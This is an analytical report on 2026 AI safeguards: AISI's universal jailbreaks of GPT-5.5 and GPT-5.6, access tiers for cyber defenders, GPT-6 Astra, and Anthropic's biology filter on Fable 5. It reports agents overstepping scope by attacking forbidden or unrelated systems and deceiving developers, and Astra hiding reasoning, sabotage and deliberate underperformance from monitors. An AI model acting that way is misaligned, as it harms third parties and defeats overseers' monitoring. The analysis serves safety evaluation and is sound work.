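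The simulation is built around common weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords, so it is a poor test of the ability to write new exploits, Anthropic's main worry about Mythos Preview. OpenAI tested that ability by having GPT-5.5 search widely used, well-defended programs for days at a time. The model found promising flaws but never produced a complete working exploit, and OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical. AISI had a version that refused less often, so AISI's scores measure the model's underlying skill rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

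Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos were as close in capability as AISI's tests suggest, the public's protection from GPT-5.5 depended on the model's safeguards.

### Six hours to a universal jailbreak

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests and added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model then blocks any answer it classifies as belonging to a forbidden category. For users outside its vetted programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI also blocks large-scale searches for flaws and the development of exploits that chain several flaws.

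AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It got the model to give forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long exchanges where the model worked as an agent.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not confirm that the final version worked, because the copy it received had a configuration fault. The fix may have worked, but the public has no independent confirmation of it. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside red-teaming campaigns, but it doesn't make the same claim about AISI's jailbreak.

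### GPT-5.6: a jailbreak in every round

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol finished AISI's simulated 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts. In a second simulation, which had antivirus software on every machine, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished.

OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards. Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, have classifiers that read the model's internal activations, much as Fable 5's probe does. When a classifier detects a likely harmful answer, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Since some of that activity is innocent, blocked users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can retry on a less capable model. On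 a deliberately difficult test set, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber material and 94.8% of the high-risk biology material.

AISI tested these safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them after each. The testers had grey-box access, meaning they could see part of the system's workings. Unlike a real attacker, they could read the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts during testing.

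In every round before the public release, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests. Some let the model complete long tasks as an agent, such as finding flaws and developing exploits. AISI often developed the jailbreaks in hours, and they appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

An elaborate disguise can get a request past the filter but can also confuse the model, so it matters whether a jailbreak preserves the model's skill. OpenAI gives no figures on this for AISI's jailbreaks, but it does for the best one found by its own automated red-teaming. With blocking off, Sol solved 83.0% of tasks on the CyberGym benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. OpenAI used more than 700,000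 GPU hours on this automated search, yet AISI's human testers found attacks that the safeguards did not stop.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June, and had similar access to its inner workings. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. It also reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

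As of late October, AISI's list of publications included no article on GPT-5.6's safeguards, so the public account is OpenAI's summary. The main finding is probably reliable, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures. But the summary leaves out the number of rounds and how long each jailbreak took.

### Why patching one jailbreak leaves others

Programmers can usually fix an ordinary software flaw by finding and correcting the faulty lines, but a safety classifier has no such lines to correct. It learns from examples to separate harmful text from harmless text, and a jailbreak is harmful text that it misclassifies as harmless. Training the classifier on a reported jailbreak and variations of it corrects how it classifies similar text, but may change little for text that it misclassifies for a different reason.

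Suppose a system has 50 weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and each patch removes the reported weakness and four related ones. After four rounds, the developer has fixed everything the testers reported, but 30 weaknesses remain. The testers would need only about two-thirds more time to find the next one than they needed to find the first.

The developer could truthfully say at that point that it had mitigated every known jailbreak. A more informative measure is how the effort needed to find a new one changes from round to round. If the patches were leaving few jailbreaks to find, each round should take the same testers much longer than the last, until they found none. AISI found jailbreaks in every round, which suggests that many weaknesses were left. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and says it aims to make them slow and costly to discover.

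Patches are still worth making because a published jailbreak can spread to thousands of people who could never have found it themselves, and a patch stops it from working. A patch does much less against someone with the skill to develop a new jailbreak.

### From minutes to hours

Breaking safeguards used to take even less time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. By then, AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

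| Model | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model in AISI's 2025 comparison | About 10 minutes | Certain categories of malicious request |
| Later model in the same comparison | About 7 hours | The same categories |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6 hours | Cyber requests supplied by OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, before its release in July 2026 | Often within hours, in each of several rounds | Cyber requests, with grey-box access |

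The figures do not show a further rise in 2026, but they do not prove that progress has stopped. GPT-5.6's testers had more information than an ordinary user, and OpenAI called the access it gave outside testers for that model unprecedented. Without that access, they might have needed far longer. People who have attacked one OpenAI model also know more when they start on the next, so an equal time could mean that the newer safeguards are better.

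The time an attack takes also depends heavily on the subject of the requests. Davies reports that attacks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting against certain kinds of misuse. A time for biology therefore can't serve as a baseline for cyber. Times also vary by developer. When AISI attacked the latest models from several companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

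Luck adds to the uncertainty. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour and needs six hours on average, it will finish within about 20 minutes one time in twenty and take more than 18 hours just as often. A difference between six and seven hours is therefore not meaningful. A 40-fold difference is much harder to attribute to luck, so the improvement in 2025 is the most convincing part of the trend.

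Davies also found that a model's capability is only weakly related to how well it resists jailbreaks, accounting for about 10% of the variation. Greater capability does not make a model secure by itself, so developers have to work for each improvement in their safeguards. Attack methods are also improving. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may become a poorer measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak.

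### Thirteen days of limited preview

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the US government's request and had told the government who the partners were. GPT-5.6 became available to the public on 9 July.

OpenAI had promised to use the preview for more testing and for coordination with its partners. The private red-teaming began on 3 June and lasted more than a month, so it must have continued into the preview. Because the July card does not separate what testers found before 26 June from what they found afterwards, outsiders cannot tell which repairs the extra 13 days made possible. The partners may also have used those 13 days to fix flaws in their own software, though maintainers usually get 90.

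By 9 July OpenAI knew that AISI had found jailbreaks in every round so far and that AISI expected to find more. OpenAI still ended the preview. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed a fuller, confidential report on the safeguards, and the company concluded that they were sufficient for general release. It promised further testing with AISI. In August it released updated versions of Sol and of Luna, the smallest model, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* states that they had the same set of safeguards as in July.

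The published test results do not explain why the government treated the two companies differently. It had imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon found a narrow jailbreak. Less than a month later, OpenAI released a model for which AISI had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks that worked on long hacking tasks. Officials may have thought Mythos 5 was more dangerous than Sol, or OpenAI's willingness to start with a preview may have reassured them. Neither would mean that GPT-5.6 had the stronger safeguards.

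### How much protection a few hours buys

Six hours of work to break a safeguard would cost $3,000 even at $500 an hour, and a universal jailbreak can be reused in other attacks or sold. If a real attacker, without AISI's experience and access, needed 100 times as long, a team of five working ordinary hours could still finish in three weeks, a modest investment for a state or a large criminal group.

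Most people who might misuse a model are not such experts, though, and will not spend weeks on it. Even an expert leaves a record of failed attempts on OpenAI's system, as on Anthropic's. If an account triggers the monitors often enough, OpenAI may review, restrict or ban it. Testers invited by OpenAI don't risk a ban, so their times don't include the delay a ban would cause.

OpenAI also argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the effort required of the attacker would increase "exponentially" if each exchange needed its own jailbreak. An attacker who gets past the filter 95% of the time would complete a 100-exchange attack only about 0.6% of the time if a single block ended it. But if the attacker could rephrase the blocked request and carry on, the attack would take about 105 tries instead of 100. The argument therefore depends on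 what OpenAI does after a block. Five blocks in one session would do little to slow the attacker, but they could give OpenAI a reason to close the account.

A universal jailbreak weakens this defence considerably. If it works in 99.9% of exchanges, an attack of 100 exchanges succeeds about 90% of the time, even if a single block would end it. The jailbreak also triggers few blocks that anyone could notice. AISI's jailbreaks worked on long agent tasks, the kind that OpenAI relies on its filters to interrupt. Once an attacker has such a jailbreak, OpenAI has to catch them by other means, such as its automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations.

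OpenAI describes those systems but does not say how often or how quickly they catch anyone. A useful experiment would have testers develop a jailbreak through ordinary customer accounts, without grey-box access, while OpenAI's enforcement staff worked as usual, unaware of the test. If OpenAI closed the accounts before the testers succeeded, the figure of six hours of expert work would be much more reassuring. If the testers succeeded and then completed a long attack unnoticed, the records would have offered little protection.

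On present evidence, the safeguards probably stop most casual misuse but only delay capable attackers. That is a problem for the worst cases OpenAI plans for: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a multi-billion-dollar bank theft. The attackers it has in mind include mid-tier states and organised criminals, who can tolerate the delay. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 would not give them everything they need, because it could not attack well-defended targets by itself from start to finish. It also argues that the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so broad access currently helps defenders more than attackers. OpenAI concedes that this advantage may narrow as models get better at attacking. The release of GPT-5.6 therefore relied on the model's limited skill as well as its filters, and a more capable model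 would need more robust filters.

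## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's tiers of access for cyber defenders

OpenAI began vetting security workers five months before it released GPT-5.6 to the public. On 5 February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks but added its most extensive cyber safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that these safeguards might hinder legitimate work. The company therefore started a pilot programme the same day, Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxed the safeguards for people who proved their identity. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. OpenAI still prohibited all these users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission.

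### From identity checks to Daybreak Blue and Red

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse less security work. It could reverse-engineer compiled programs, letting analysts look for malware or flaws without the source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

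Anthropic had picked the members of Project Glasswing itself. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted to use objective criteria and automate the checks over time. However, OpenAI still decided who could use its most permissive models. In May, according to *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), individuals verified their identity on a web page, companies applied through an OpenAI representative, and researchers needed an invitation to use the newest specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

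On 10 August OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, which it described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with full cyber safeguards | The same general models, with safeguards relaxed for defensive work | Models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber |
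| Intended work | Anything the public safeguards allow | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to intrusions, checking patches | Advanced research on flaws, exploit development, authorised attacks on a client's systems |
| Who qualifies | Any customer | Approved individuals and organisations that do authorised defensive work | Approved applicants whose authorised work needs the specialised models |
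| Checks | No special vetting | Identity verification, legal attestations, account security, monitoring | The same kinds of check, after a separate request |

OpenAI also announced that from 1 September every individual Daybreak account would need a hardware security key, a small device the user must have to log in.

A person's identity is easier to verify than their intentions. OpenAI limits members to approved uses and has them attest that their work is legitimate. The attestation gives OpenAI grounds to end the arrangement with a member who lied, but it doesn't prove that a penetration tester has a client's permission to attack a particular server. OpenAI therefore relies on monitoring to detect when members go beyond what they declared.

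When monitors flag an account, an automated system reviews it more closely, and sometimes a person does too, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI may then watch the account more, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, cut off the most advanced cyber or biology capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. Individual members who don't turn on the required account security drop back to standard access. OpenAI says the thresholds vary between products and will change, but it doesn't say what they are or how many members have lost access.

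### What the August completion test measured

OpenAI tested how often each version would respond to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its public safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about how often it refused.

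For Sol, Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters that screen cyber requests but leaves the model unchanged. Removing the filters raised the completion rate by half a percentage point, much less than changing the training did, so the model's own training must account for nearly all the refusals in this test.

The model had usually refused already, leaving the filters few answers to stop, so the test doesn't show that they are useless. The filters matter more when a jailbreak gets past the model's training, and OpenAI does not say that the test used jailbreaks. To measure the filters alone, OpenAI could put the public filters on GPT-5.6-Cyber and count how many of its answers they stop.

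Other results in the system card show that the filters also provide most of the protection against less extreme requests. A proof-of-concept exploit is code that shows a flaw can be exploited.

| Share of requests completed | Sol, standard | Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
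| Advanced requests from the August test | 1.5% | 2.0% | – | 3.5% |

Sol would write most proof-of-concept exploits if the public filters didn't block them. It refuses most of the advanced work even without the filters. OpenAI needs two tiers because it can turn off a filter for one account, but it has to train another model to offer work that Sol has learned to refuse.

The August test measured how often the models responded to requests, so a completed request may include an exploit that doesn't work. On tests of skill, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that included writing reports, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test, under the standard limit on the number of steps. Sol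 was therefore at least as good as GPT-5.6-Cyber at some of the work, even though it declined 98% of the advanced requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted 95% of them. A jailbreak that got Sol to respond to those requests would give an attacker most of what Daybreak Red offers.

One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a tool that gets around the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Stolen cookies can let a thief into someone's accounts without a password, but a company might also hire testers to simulate that theft. GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain a method, while Sol refused with and without its filters. Red depends heavily on vetting because, once a model answers requests like this, OpenAI has little protection against misuse other than knowing who the user is.

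### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber a rating of High. On 1 September it announced that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to reach Critical, the level at which a model can develop zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems without human help.

The benchmark scores were the weaker evidence. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3%. But the flaws in ExploitBench were public, and Astra's training data probably covered some of them. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from 2024 that it had memorized. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff. Astra again beat Sol by a wide margin and used two zero-days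 that nobody had told it about.

OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. They gave it a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could watch for safety problems and check the results but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that broke out of the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the build they had given it lacked some of the official release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the kernel within 12 hours and used one to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

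Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's solutions used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

There is therefore good evidence that Astra can break into a well-defended program by itself, but two successes in OpenAI's laboratory don't show that it can break into many systems. Irregular may have used stricter settings or given the model less time. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation of the evidence.

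### What the public version refuses

Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that it began reaching Business and Pro customers a day later. The public version does ordinary programming and can run software and browse the web. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* that it declines more advanced security tasks, such as creating working proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI's figures fit that description, since public Astra completed only 2.4% of such requests, less than half the rate of Sol, a weaker model.

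OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber capabilities first, and vetted defenders in Daybreak Blue would get them later. It also says that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than OpenAI ultimately wants.

OpenAI can also switch on stricter refusals for accounts whose record suggests high risk. Astra then declines most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally allow, and the monitors check more of the user's history. Someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking requests might therefore get less help as suspicion grows, even if OpenAI doesn't have enough evidence to justify a ban. Honest testers can look suspicious too, and those who are restricted can apply for trusted access.

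### The jailbreak tests

OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts written by automated attackers. With the outer filters off, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison favours Astra, because the attackers had written the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. Some of the attackers had also supplied training data for Astra, but half of the prompts came from one that had not. About one in twelve of the cyber prompts worked on the model alone, and an attacker would still have to get past the filters.

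OpenAI also tried to jailbreak the complete system with its filters on. Old jailbreaks no longer produced exploits on ExploitBench. A search for new jailbreaks found some that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that unlocked forbidden behaviour without making the model less capable.

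That is a better result than GPT-5.6's, but the public account of Astra's jailbreak tests doesn't include a similar attempt by AISI, which found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. The private testers' failure is some evidence that Astra's safeguards are strong, because they could see which layer blocked each attempt. The evidence would be stronger if AISI had also tried for several weeks and failed.

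### When the model attacks without being asked

All these safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model. Vetting and jailbreak tests do little to stop a model from attacking someone without being told to. In July, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident led OpenAI to treat unauthorised action by a model as a separate danger.

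OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a second, forbidden target in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its public safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases. (OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time.) Astra never attacked the forbidden target. OpenAI cautions that this result, from such an unusual test, doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

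AISI's results were less reassuring. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so no real systems were at risk. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects unrelated to the exercise. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust.

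When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they explicitly ruled it out, the number fell to 2 of 500. In the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra always considered what was in scope and often went ahead anyway, so misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain the behavior. It frequently asked for permission but sometimes carried on after receiving only an automated reply.

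The Next Web later reported a higher rate from AISI's own account of the tests, 29.2% of runs compared with 6.3% for Sol. If that comparison holds, Astra was worse than Sol in this setting, although OpenAI calls Astra its best-aligned model. Astra often identified the environment as possibly simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected the model's behavior. A model that attacks only what it correctly identifies as simulated is less dangerous, but AISI points out that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they attacked it.

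AISI's tests are more relevant to vetted customers than to the public, because trusted access relaxes the filters that might interrupt such an attack. An honest defender could still start an agent that breaks into someone else's system. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to keep agents away from production systems and the open internet, specify what the agents may attack, and have a second model review risky actions before the agents take them.

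### Monitoring tool use, and a model that is harder to read

OpenAI added a monitor to Astra's public release that checks for unauthorised actions when the model uses tools. The monitor reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. It can pause or end the task if it detects a severe problem. It runs while the model works and doesn't approve each step in advance, so harm can occur before it reacts.

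The monitor's coverage also depends on how customers connect. For some API requests, it can check each one and send an alert, but it can't link them into a complete task or pause the conversation. It doesn't cover one older interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

The monitor can also rely less on Astra's chain of thought than on earlier models'. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official had a certain nickname and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered correctly.

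A model that can do this could in principle leave a harmful plan out of its visible reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could do so without the specialised monitors noticing. It could also sometimes hide sabotage from the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests it can hide only tasks that need little written reasoning.

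Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to evade monitoring, so they show its ability to do so, not its inclination. The model's actions can also reveal what its reasoning leaves out. In the test with the forbidden target, a monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions detected every successful attack. Because hacking usually leaves traces in the actions, losing information from the reasoning matters less for hacking than for subtle sabotage, where a deliberate error looks like an honest one. It matters even less when people misuse Astra, because the misuse filters can check the requests and answers directly.

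### Google's restricted first release

Google announced its own flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and gave it first to vetted cybersecurity partners and its own staff. Partners get the model through the Fairwind Program, whose priorities include governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that only approved teams within each organisation may use the model and that partners may not resell or share their access. Google planned to extend access next to paid API customers and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, but had not set a date as of early October.

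Google gave defenders Argon first and made the public wait while it worked on safeguards. This is closer to Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview than to OpenAI's release of Astra, since OpenAI sold the public a filtered version within days while most defenders waited for the advanced capabilities. In Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, the product lead Tulsee Doshi says that Google's approach gives it more confidence and gets a model trained for cyber defence to defenders as soon as possible. It also means that Google's public filters don't have to work from the first day. The drawback is that customers who want Argon for legal or financial work must wait because of its cyber risks.

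### What vetting can miss

Vetting reduces the number of people who can misuse a model but can't reduce it to zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Daybreak covered 5,000 individuals and 500 teams of 20, and that one person in a thousand turned malicious or lost control of an account each year. That would be 15 compromised users a year, and even one of them could do serious damage. With Blue access, Astra completes 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, and it can find zero-days to exploit.

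An insider is the hardest case, because a dishonest employee of a security firm can pass every identity check and make requests that look like their colleagues' requests. Verification still helps, since an insider who knows that OpenAI has their name may fear getting caught. That fear is a weaker deterrent for someone working for a foreign state that will protect them.

Hardware keys make account theft less likely, because a thief who tricks a user into giving up a password still lacks the device. They don't help once malware has taken over a computer where the user is already logged in. OpenAI announced the requirement for individual accounts, so an organisation's access may depend on how well it guards its own logins and API keys. Such safeguards can fail, as when the hacktivist used other people's API keys in spring 2026.

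Security vendors pose another difficulty because they may use the model for customers the developer has never vetted. OpenAI warned in April that it may know less about the user and the purpose when requests come through another company's platform, and that it may limit permissive models where it keeps no records. Vendors can label each request with a customer code, which lets OpenAI block one customer without blocking the others, but OpenAI has to trust the vendor to label requests honestly. Google can expel a partner for breaking its ban on resale, but the ban doesn't help it detect violations. A vendor that sells only finished reports and patches gives customers much less access to the model's capabilities than one that lets them write their own prompts.

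Stricter vetting would reduce these risks but would also exclude more defenders. OpenAI already limits access for what it calls high-risk entities and jurisdictions, though honest researchers in those jurisdictions also need to fix software. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them, and the public version of Astra will rarely build an exploit to check whether a reported flaw is real. Unless OpenAI approves them for Blue, the volunteer will have to test the flaw by hand or use a model with weaker safeguards that is also available to attackers.

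## Biology on Fable 5: broad blocking, then verified researchers

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost every question about biology, even basic ones about health, and passed them to a weaker Opus model. Programmers faced much looser limits and could use Fable 5 to debug code and fix known flaws without special approval.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the broad blocking as a tradeoff for releasing the model early. A classifier has to distinguish ordinary biology from work that could serve a weapon, and Anthropic had not yet trained one to do this precisely. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everybody by weeks or months, while using an imprecise one let people in other fields start at once. Anthropic knew that this would frustrate legitimate biology users, but it thought misuse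 in biology could be catastrophic.

Harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones because useful biology often involves dangerous material. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Someone planning harm can therefore describe the work as vaccine or drug research, and much of the description may be true. Anthropic also cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes.

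The broad filter caused few problems for many people. A patient who asked about a blood test still got an answer from an Opus model, and Opus models are good at such questions. The filter disrupted longer work more. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests stopped some sessions mid-task, and quotes a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

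### The revision of 7 August

Over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of rules it uses to generate training examples. The new rules describe harmless uses in much more detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on them. Anthropic then retrained the classifier and deployed it on 7 August. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

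| Request | At launch | From 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding symptoms or a lab result, learning biology | Usually went to a weaker model | Fable 5 usually answers |
| Clinical tasks for health professionals | Usually went to a weaker model | Fable 5 answers more often |
| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Went to a weaker model | Goes to Opus 5 |
| Clearly harmful requests | Blocked | Blocked |

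The change mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

It is unclear what the 85% figure measures. In August, Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose that 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch came from dual-use research, which stays blocked. If the total fell by 85%, harmless fallbacks dropped from 90 to 5, or by 94%. If only harmless fallbacks fell by 85%, about 24 of the original 100 fallbacks remain. Both would be large improvements, but the second leaves over 50% more fallbacks than the first.

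Fable 5.2, released in November, reduced biology blocks further, by about 40% from Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most biology research tasks still go to Opus 5.

### What the narrower filter might miss

These figures all count blocks, so they show how much less the filter disrupts users but not how many harmful requests now get through. On that, Anthropic wrote only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It gave no false-negative rate, number of test requests or red-teaming results for the revised filter.

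The omission matters because the two filters can fail in different ways. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology misses a dangerous question mainly when it fails to recognise it as biology. The revised classifier also has to distinguish dangerous biology from medicine and teaching, so an attacker who could not have hidden that a question was about biology may now be able to present it as a clinical question.

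Suppose Anthropic ran 1,000 harmful requests through both versions and the old one missed 5. The 85% figure would be the same whether the new one missed 5 or 50. To show whether the new version misses more, Anthropic would need to publish both versions' misses on the same requests, with and without attempts to disguise them. When it released Fable 5.1, it described outside stress tests of the cyber safeguards, but its summary of the biology safeguards gave only the fall in false positives. Help Net Security reports the company's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but both of those versions came after the August change.

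The added risk may be small, because Anthropic widened access to harmless questions and kept blocking all questions on the subjects closest to weapons work. An attacker who can get help only with questions that look like a nurse's or a student's probably gains little beyond what a textbook offers. But this assumes the classifier follows Anthropic's rules, and trained classifiers do not always do so.

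### What Anthropic's tests found

Since Mythos Preview, Anthropic has treated its strongest models as past CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card, says the model could give "specific, actionable information" that might save even experts substantial time. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe with the model's safeguards in place to be "very low but not negligible".

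Anthropic has not found any model past CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In August it wrote that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, such as one developing a biological weapon. The two findings are compatible, although the second sounds close to saying that the model had passed CB-2, because a model can save a capable team a lot of time and still be unable to replace the rare specialist whom CB-2 is about. That uplift also explains why Anthropic blocks so much biology on a model it places below CB-2.

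Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with expert red-teaming, automated tests and an exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI experts. It found the model more capable than Mythos 5 but still short of CB-2. The latest results, for Mythos 5.2, are in the November system card, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model on one of two research scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports.

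| Measure | Result with Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Bacteriophage participants who said the task was impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who said the same | 14 of 16 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days (8.4 for Opus 5.5) |
| Best feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies the model made the work about seven times as fast. Neither that estimate nor the participants' opinions show how a similar team would have done without the model. The low feasibility scores are better evidence on CB-2, because a team that quickly reaches an unworkable plan has not replaced a leading specialist. The system card says the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging what was new and which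 technical details mattered.

thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants to know what score would have put it over. Scores rise a little with each model, and without a number fixed in advance Anthropic can call every rise too small to matter. He doubts that this method would catch the model that finally makes the difference.

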